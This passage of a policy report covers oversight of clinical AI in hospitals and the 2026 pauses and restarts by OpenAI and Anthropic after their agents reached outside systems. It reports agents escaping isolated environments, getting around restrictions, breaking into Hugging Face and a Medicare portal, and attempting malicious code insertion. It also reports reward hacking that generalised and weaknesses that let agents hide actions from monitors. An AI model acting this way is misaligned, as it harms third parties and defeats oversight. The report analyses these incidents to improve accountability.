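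For surgery, Hashimoto and colleagues recommend telling the patient much more. The surgeon should explain whether the AI helps with diagnosis, guides the instruments or carries out part of the operation. The patient should also hear what could go wrong, how the surgeon can override the AI, what training the surgeon has had with it, and what care would be like without it. This is a lot to cover before an operation, but it makes sense when the AI performs part of it.

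None of these documents has a rule for a system under special monitoring. Ordinary principles of consent suggest that its patients should know more. The hospital has a particular reason to doubt the system, and many people would want to know that before agreeing to its use. A patient on heparin could learn in a minute that software adjusts the drip, that it recently gave another patient too much, that clinicians now check every change within an hour, and that a clinician can set the dose instead.

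The way hospitals treat doctors offers an argument against this. Hospitals generally keep focused reviews confidential and don't tell patients that their surgeon is under one, partly because colleagues would be less frank if their criticism became public and because an unproven concern could ruin a career. Both reasons are weaker for software. Disclosure could also frighten patients into refusing a system that is safer than the tired doctor who would replace it. The hospital can tell patients that the system is safer if it has the evidence, but it often won't have that evidence soon after a deviation.

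How much a hospital tells patients should depend on what the system may do alone. If a clinician approves every dose beforehand, the patient is getting ordinary supervised care, and a general notice is probably enough. If the software acts before a clinician reviews the dose, the hospital should ask for the patient's consent and offer an alternative. Consent means little if there is no alternative, and an unconscious patient can't give it. In either case, the hospital should keep requiring approval beforehand for longer. Consent also can't replace a missing safeguard, since a patient can't judge whether 3,000 adjustments without a problem are enough.

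If a deviation has affected someone, the hospital should tell that person what the system did, what the effect was and what treatment they need, without waiting for engineers to find the cause. A clinical ethics committee can't order anything, but it could help decide how to explain uncertainty to the patient, which is close to the work it already does.

### Hospitals without enough staff

The oversight described above requires staff with time to do it. Duke-Margolis (2024) worked with six US health systems that had set up AI governance in the preceding years, interviewed others, and found the process resource-intensive at all of them. These organisations had chosen to invest in it. Hashimoto and colleagues expect many hospitals and practices to lack the money and technical skill to build such oversight alone.

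The Joint Commission guidance makes some allowance for this by letting hospitals give the work to existing quality and safety teams and obtain monitoring from vendors. The certification is also open to critical access hospitals, the small, mostly rural hospitals that receive special Medicare payments, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Vendor monitoring is much better than none, but it leaves the vendor judging its own product.

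Small hospitals are short of patients as well as money and staff. In the heparin example, the hospital collected 3,000 supervised adjustments from 250 patients in one month. A hospital with ten such patients a month would need 25 months to collect as many, and the vendor would probably have updated the software several times by then. A small hospital therefore can't realistically produce its own evidence that a repaired system is safe.

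A small hospital could rely on a larger hospital's supervised record and check only what depends on local conditions. It would check, for example, whether the software reads its laboratory results correctly, whether the pump enforces its limits, and whether the doses look right for the last 50 patients. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest partnerships with other health systems, specialty societies and insurers, and shared databases that could show how an AI system performs in different places. Several small hospitals could also share one AI committee, as long as each keeps the power to stop the software in its own building.

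Even with that help, a small hospital can't safely switch off the software unless someone on duty can set heparin doses by hand. If nobody on the night shift can do this, the hospital shouldn't let the software act alone.

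## General-purpose AI agents: pauses and restarts decided by developers

A hospital can withdraw an AI tool it uses but has no power over an agent that a company is still training or testing. In 2026, agents from the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The companies themselves decided what to stop, what to repair and when to resume.

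Most of the work the two companies stopped was research. *Reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, was affected most. Neither company stopped developing AI altogether, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August.

| What stopped | For how long | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model | OpenAI gave no dates | New tests, further training, a monitor for whole sessions |
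| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Attack tests, repairs, no live internet |
| Outside tests of the hacking ability of Anthropic's unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | New rules for the testers |
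| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Real-time blocking, and manual review for some |

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI staff were using a model that could work alone for very long periods. On one task, they told it to post its results only on an internal channel. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to publish results on a code-sharing site, so it got around its restrictions and published them there. On another task, it tried to get other systems' private solutions and kept trying after a security check blocked it. OpenAI paused access to the model, whose behavior its existing tests hadn't revealed because earlier models had usually given up at such barriers.

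According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then built tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. OpenAI also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out. The low rating may be fair for a research computer, but the same command could be deadly on a server that runs a hospital's drug pumps.

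The replay was a sensible test of the repair, but OpenAI published no catch rate, number of replays or pass mark. It decided on its own judgement that limited internal access could resume. On 20 July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

On the same day, OpenAI shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The clean record is consistent with this incident because it concerned only staff using one restored model, but for the same reason it is little evidence of how OpenAI's other agents behaved.

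### After the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part and that an internal research model was the main driver. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model and barred its researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026).

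OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

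The incident was only one reason for these measures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also found signs that Astra, an upcoming model that took no part in the intrusion, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Limits on Astra for that reason aren't post-incident oversight in this report's sense, because they respond to the model's abilities rather than its actions.

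One of the new rules handles uncertainty well. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule can't undo anything an agent does before staff step in. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of that used by the activity being monitored.

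Isolation and monitoring also do not change how the agents tend to behave. Axios reports that OpenAI found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the intrusion. The company therefore had to change how it trains models as well as where it runs them. It also built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

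The improvement is large, but it was measured on one test that the developer designed and ran. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. A model may also behave better when it recognises it is being tested.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training without internet access reached an outside chatbot. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

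Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment, and they succeeded in several ways. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

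This test was more demanding than a replay of the original incident because the agents could look for new routes. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That finding does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI found the exact cause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. According to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, the company couldn't establish the specific route. If The Geek is right, OpenAI restarted without meeting the usual first condition, which is that the cause is known and repaired. Closing every route it could find is a reasonable substitute only if the search was thorough.

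The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a second model, which monitors the one in training, detected the September incident. OpenAI has since introduced a central shutdown system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the shutdown system fails, it blocks the models until it is working again. That is the right default for research, where an interruption wastes time and money, but an insulin pump or a moving car would need a different one.

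Ending the pause didn't restore live internet access during training. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described training without it as the responsible approach. In this report's terms, a targeted restriction replaced the suspension. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't described what those safeguards would look like, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

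OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

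### Anthropic's partial restart

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside company's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told they had no internet access. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

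Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company paused and how it resumed. It stopped outside tests of the hacking ability of unreleased models, and briefly its own. Its internal tests resumed with software that blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now:

- check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation;
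- confirm that each task can actually be solved;
- tell the model what is in and out of bounds;
- monitor it continuously and end any run that goes out of bounds.

An agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it, which may take it outside its limits. Requiring tasks to be solvable therefore reduces this risk without changing the model.

Anthropic resumed training in stages after pausing higher-risk training environments, which are sets of tasks and the simulated systems they run on. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, while some environments were waiting for manual review and others for better blocking software. Resuming each part when it is ready is safer than restarting everything on one date, as long as the reviews are good. Anthropic admits that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false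 alarms.

To investigate the cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to reward it. In simulations, that model attacked systems outside its test environment. Several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating can make it reckless elsewhere. It doesn't prove that such rewards caused the real incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim they were the only cause.

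Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it has since added tests for it. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review by METR, so the testing and most of the training restarted before any outsider had reported on the incidents.

Anthropic also postponed an earlier stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That delay therefore doesn't belong with these cases.

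### The Medicare portal, and which incidents were safety-critical

The case closest to health services is the intrusion into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Geek reports that OpenAI has admitted its models gained unintended access to Australian government sites during internal training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and acknowledged that the company had responded inadequately.

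The time between discovery and notification matters because the apology covered the response as well as the access. Until an agency knows about an intrusion, it can't check whether records were opened or changed. It also can't suspend an agent that belongs to someone else. It can close its own portal, but then people who use the service lose access to the portal because of the developer's mistake.

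A failure is safety-critical if it can directly injure people or disable something that keeps them safe. An agent's intrusion into a health insurance portal would be safety-critical if the agent could alter information that clinicians rely on or block a payment that a patient needs to get treatment, even if it changed nothing. If the agent could only read claims, the harm would be to privacy.

By this test, the long-horizon model's unwanted publication and the September contact with a chatbot were not safety-critical. The Hugging Face intrusion was a serious security breach, but the platform is used to share models, not to treat patients or steer vehicles. Whether Anthropic's three incidents were safety-critical depends on what the affected systems did.

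Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They included an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Hospitals and carmakers also build on open-source software, so such an attack could reach safety-critical systems that the agent never targeted.

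The accounts of these incidents describe no physical injuries. The incidents are still relevant to medicine and transport because the agents exceeded their authorised scope to finish a task. A hospital that gave a similar agent access to its records or equipment would have to assume that it might do the same.

### Whether developers should set their own terms

Speed is the main argument for letting developers decide. OpenAI could shut down its training service the day it discovered the problem, while California took 22 days to suspend Cruise. Developers also know their systems well and can stop one kind of work while allowing another. An outside official who knew the system less well might halt everything, including the safety research needed to fix the problem.

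The pauses were also costly, which is some evidence that the companies took the problem seriously. Nobody else had a clear duty to decide whether to pause or restart the agents. OpenAI's framework for complying with California's and the EU's rules on advanced AI covers models released to the public, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight. Most of the incidents happened during training, testing or internal use.

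A developer, like any restricted company, has a financial reason to restart early, and it risks falling behind its competitors if it waits. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has complained about making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Under these pressures, even a developer that sincerely wants to be safe can be too easily satisfied with its own repairs.

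The companies' record gives some support to this worry. In its technical report on Hugging Face, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The September incident came about a month after OpenAI announced strengthened safeguards in August. It was much less serious and the monitor caught it, so the safeguards may well have helped, but they did not completely seal the environment.

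Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to disclose. On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk training for several weeks. The pause had probably begun before the Axios article appeared.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further cases in September, along with a new internal process for reporting safety problems. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may eventually change how a company behaves,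 but it is far too slow to settle week-to-week decisions about restarting training runs.

Developers' speed and knowledge are much stronger reasons to let them decide when to stop an agent than when to restart it. Stopping too soon loses the developer some time, but restarting too soon may harm other people. The developer should therefore be free to stop the agent immediately, but someone who doesn't profit from the restart should check that the conditions for it have been met.

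### Outside evaluators

One proposal is to place *embedded evaluators* inside the company. These are outside specialists who work there with access close to an employee's. Anthropic pledged to allow this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
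|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results on internal-only models |
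| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

This access is useful, and OpenAI can't redact Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. OpenAI replies that the terms balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments.

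The agreements also don't give any of the evaluators a veto over a restart. Even an evaluator with a veto would need to have access before an incident. The September pause lasted 11 days, while 65 days passed between Altman's pledge and the signed agreements. An organisation that has to negotiate access after an incident will usually get it after training has resumed. If METR had already had full access, it could have tried to break OpenAI's repairs during those 11 days, or perhaps with another week.

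### Safety cases before training continues

The other main proposal is to require a safety case before a company continues training. Safety-critical industries have long used these structured arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Applying them to training is harder, because the developer has to argue about a model whose abilities will change during training.

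In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Insider later reported that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. OpenAI's November post also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release.

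After an incident, a safety case would be most useful if it specified what evidence would stop the run. For the September restart, it might have stated that training would halt again if any agent reached the live internet, and could then resume only if an outside team tried and failed to break the repaired environment. The company would then find it harder to lower its standard under pressure.

So far, OpenAI's reviews have been internal. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. In Britain's nuclear industry, by contrast, a regulator assesses the operator's safety case and can refuse permission. Without such a regulator, a safety case mostly helps a careful company organise its thinking.

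OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass set levels of ability. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how to enforce these standards and what role governments would play. OpenAI's leaders suggest measuring ability mainly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI published because they come from its own internal code.

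The *Singapore Consensus*, a report on AI safety research by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), treats enforcement as the larger problem. It concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and someone holds them to account.
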